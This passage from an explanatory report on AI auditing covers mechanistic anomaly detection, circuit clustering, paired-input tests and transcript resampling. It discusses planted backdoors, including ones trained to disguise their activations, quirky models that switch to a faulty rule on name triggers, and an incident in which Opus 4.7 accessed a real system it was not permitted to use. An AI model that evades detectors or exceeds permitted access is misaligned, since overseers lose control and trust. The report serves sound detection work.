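Across 48 image classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a kind of image left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a common measure based on activations. Banerjee and colleagues say their method predicts from the weights alone, but finding the circuits requires images of several kinds, even if none are of the kind left out. They prove that with enough kinds of image, the score will rank models correctly, but the proof assumes that more accurate models always have higher scores. The correlation of 0.88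 is evidence that they usually do, with exceptions.

### Flagging unfamiliar processing

Evaluators can use mechanistic anomaly detection to check whether a model produced an output by its usual mechanism. They choose a trusted set of inputs on which they are satisfied with how the model works, and a detector flags new inputs that the model seems to process differently. Evaluators don't need to understand the usual mechanism or to have seen an unusual one before.

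Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models trained to switch between two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors' trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names that were not in the trusted set.

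One standard detector measures how far an activation h lies from the average trusted activation μ:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ adjusts for how much trusted activations normally vary in each direction. For example, a deviation of 3 counts as 3 in a direction where they typically vary by 1, but as 0.3 where they typically vary by 10.

The results depended heavily on the subject and the model. These are average AUROCs over the detectors, with the best result in brackets:

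| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Some low scores have explanations other than a flaw in the detectors. Llama never properly learned the switch on certain other subjects, so there was no switch to detect. On population questions, the correct answers also shifted from nearly all "true" in the easy set to nearly all "false" in the hard one. The detectors failed more clearly on sentiment, where Llama did learn to treat the two kinds of name differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique isn't ready for high-stakes use.

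Encouragingly, detection didn't depend on wrong answers. In Mistral, the distance detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, so output tests can't distinguish them, and 0.790 on questions where the answers differ. But the detector may have responded to how the model represents Bob-like names rather than to which method it was using. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, the detector did better on most tasks, which suggests that names were part of the signal.

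Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's error on each input. For a new input, where the right answer is unknown, they measure error against the unaltered model's answer. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their errors should rise and fall together across the copies. Keenan et al. use errors rather than activations because an attacker can craft inputs whose activations look normal.

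Suppose four altered copies have errors of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 on a trusted input. If their errors on a new input are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the two sets of errors have a correlation of 1. If their errors on the new input are instead 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, and the method flags the new input if the correlation is as weak for the other trusted inputs.

On language models with several types of planted backdoor, this method had AUROCs of at least 0.98, even when the backdoors were trained to disguise their activations. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

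These results are much better than those on the quirky models, but backdoors may be easier to detect than the switches that arise in ordinary training. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely on weight directions that barely affect normal performance, since ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep a backdoor separate from the usual mechanism. A natural switch may share most of its parts with that mechanism, as the Pythia copying circuits did, and the errors would then still be correlated. The method also gives unfamiliar images low correlations, which is useful for a general monitor, but an evaluator couldn't tell from a flag alone whether the model had switched mechanisms or just received an unfamiliar image.

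### Methods that need only outputs

Evaluators without access to the weights can write pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. If the feature shouldn't matter and the output changes, the model is responding to something it should ignore. For example, Sun found that phi-1.5 becomes less accurate when someone adds meaningless parentheses, and measuring this doesn't require finding a circuit.

Evaluators should write the same pairs in both regions, because a single pair can't show that the response is specific to one. In the toy assistant, adding a listed word to a harmless request makes no difference in a chat, but raises refusals from 0% to 100% in a longer task. We would expect this difference if rule B operates only in tasks.

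A smaller difference could also occur without a change of mechanism. If a model already refuses 99% of certain requests in chats, a suspicious word can raise that rate by at most one point, even if the same mechanism responds to the word in every setting. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing requests that the model refuses about half the time in each setting. Rephrasing the same question isn't enough. Johnston and colleagues tried a version of this on Mistral, measuring how far its answers shifted when they rephrased the prompt. The method detected the faulty rule with an average AUROC of 0.506, where 0.5 is chance.

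Evaluators can apply the same logic partway through a task by editing a transcript and resampling from that point, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. They compare many continuations of the edited transcript with many continuations of the original. In Anthropic's test, the notice that access was not permitted lowered Opus 4.7's rate of accessing the real system by 46 percentage points. If each rate came from 100 runs, the margin of error on that difference would be about 12 points. Evaluators should also test a harmless edit of similar length, in case any interruption changes the model's behaviour.

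The evaluator first has to decide where to edit, and can do this by resampling from successive steps without changing anything. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of continuations from step 20, 12% from step 30 and 85% from step 31. Something at step 31 probably mattered, so the evaluator can remove the new information at that step and resample. If the rate drops back to 12%, the information caused the increase. If it stays at 85%, something the model wrote may have committed it to breaking the rule.

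Editing a transcript can cause the change of mechanism that evaluators are looking for. GPT-OSS-20B often detected an altered number in its arithmetic and worked around it. Resampling also requires a system that lets evaluators replace part of a transcript, including the model's reasoning if they want to edit it.

The third approach is to look for a sudden break in accuracy as problems get harder. If a model repeats one step and gets it right 98% of the time, its accuracy on n steps should be 0.98ⁿ, or about 92% on four steps, 89% on six and 87% on seven. A drop to 60% at seven would need another explanation. Sun found smooth declines within groups of addition problems and steep drops between them, for example when one of two six-digit numbers gained a digit.

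An error curve can break even when the mechanism stays the same. The models that looked only one column ahead for a carry became much less accurate when they had to add more numbers, although they were probably applying the same rule. A model can also switch between two equally accurate mechanisms without causing a break. An error curve is therefore most useful for choosing where to run a more specific test.

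### An audit with two methods

Clustering can suggest where a mechanism changes, and paired inputs can test whether the change matters. The following invented audit uses both methods as described above. A developer claims that a small open model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests, both in chats and during longer tasks.

The auditor tests the model with 500 harmful requests in chats and 500 during longer tasks. The model refuses 490 in each setting, so the claim seems to hold.

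**Clustering.** The auditor pairs each refused request with a harmless one and scores how much each connection contributes to the difference between refusing and complying. The prompts fall into three clusters. One contains nearly all the chat requests, while the other two divide the task requests between them. The auditor finds a circuit for each and cross-tests them on held-out requests, with these results for faithfulness:

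| Circuit found on | Cluster 1 (chats) | Cluster 2 (tasks) | Cluster 3 (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The circuits found on clusters 2 and 3 each work well on the other cluster, so the auditor merges the two. The chat circuit fails on tasks, and vice versa. To check whether this failure is noise, the auditor splits the chat requests at random and repeats the circuit search on each half. Each circuit scores at least 0.86 on the other half, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.35.

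**Paired inputs.** The auditor now has a reason to compare chats with tasks, but doesn't know how they differ. In the task clusters, the connections with the highest scores carry information from explicit words such as "malware", and nearly every request in the test set contains such a word. The auditor therefore writes 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, each with and without an explicit word. The auditor then sends every version in both the chat and task settings.

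| Requests | Refused with the word | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in chats | 99% | 97% |
| Harmful, in tasks | 98% | 41% |
| Harmless, in chats | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless, in tasks | 38% | 2% |

Removing the word lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 2 percentage points in chats and 57 percentage points in tasks. With 200 requests, the 41% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the claimed 90% is far outside that margin.

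The auditor accepts the claim for chats like those tested and rejects it for tasks. The auditor also reports that during tasks, the model refuses about 98% of harmful requests that contain an explicit word and about 41% of those that don't.

The auditor could still be wrong about why the model fails. Perhaps the model uses one mechanism everywhere, and long tasks make harm harder to recognise. That would explain the 41%, but not why explicit words make the model refuse so many more harmless requests in tasks than in chats. To test their explanation, the auditor could ablate the connections that carry the explicit words. If the model relies on those connections only in tasks, refusals should fall in tasks and remain high in chats. The practical conclusion holds either way, because the auditor observed the failures directly.

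Neither clustering nor paired inputs would have been enough alone here. The model refused nearly every request used for clustering, so an auditor with only the clusters would have seen no safety problem. An auditor with only paired inputs could have found the problem, but only after guessing which of many words and settings to vary.

### Limits on what evaluators can detect

An outside evaluator of a closed model usually can't run the first half of this audit. As with TRACE, outsiders can run the steps that rely on outputs but need the developer's help with the rest. A developer could run the circuit search and publish the cross-test results, but outsiders would have to trust that the search was fair. The choice of search matters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the measured overlap between circuits is unstable and depends on how researchers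 prune and compare them.

Circuit methods are also slow. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, finding a circuit for 32 images takes about 1,585 milliseconds, compared with 123 for running the model on them. An approximation is about five times faster. Taking thirteen times as long as a normal run is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand short prompts, but it would be hard to justify for every request to a large model. The language models in these circuit studies had at most 9 billion parameters and usually gave short answers. In a long agent task, harm may result from a series of actions, so it isn't obvious which output to use when scoring the connections.

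False alarms are a bigger problem when switches are rare. Suppose an anomaly detector catches 90% of switched inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the switch is on for one input in a thousand. Among 10,000 inputs, it would catch 9 of the 10 switched ones and flag about 500 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Clustering and circuit comparisons can also produce false alarms by flagging structural differences that don't affect the computation. Transfer tests help filter these out, but they can miss small effects. Makou and colleagues' main test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

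Nearly all these methods also need inputs that trigger each mechanism. If the auditor had included no long tasks, every prompt would have fallen into the chat cluster, and the circuit would have passed every cross-test. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a partial exception, because it needs only trusted inputs in advance and can run while the model is in use. It could flag the first request of an untested kind, but only after someone sent it, and a person would still have to find out whether the unfamiliar processing was dangerous.
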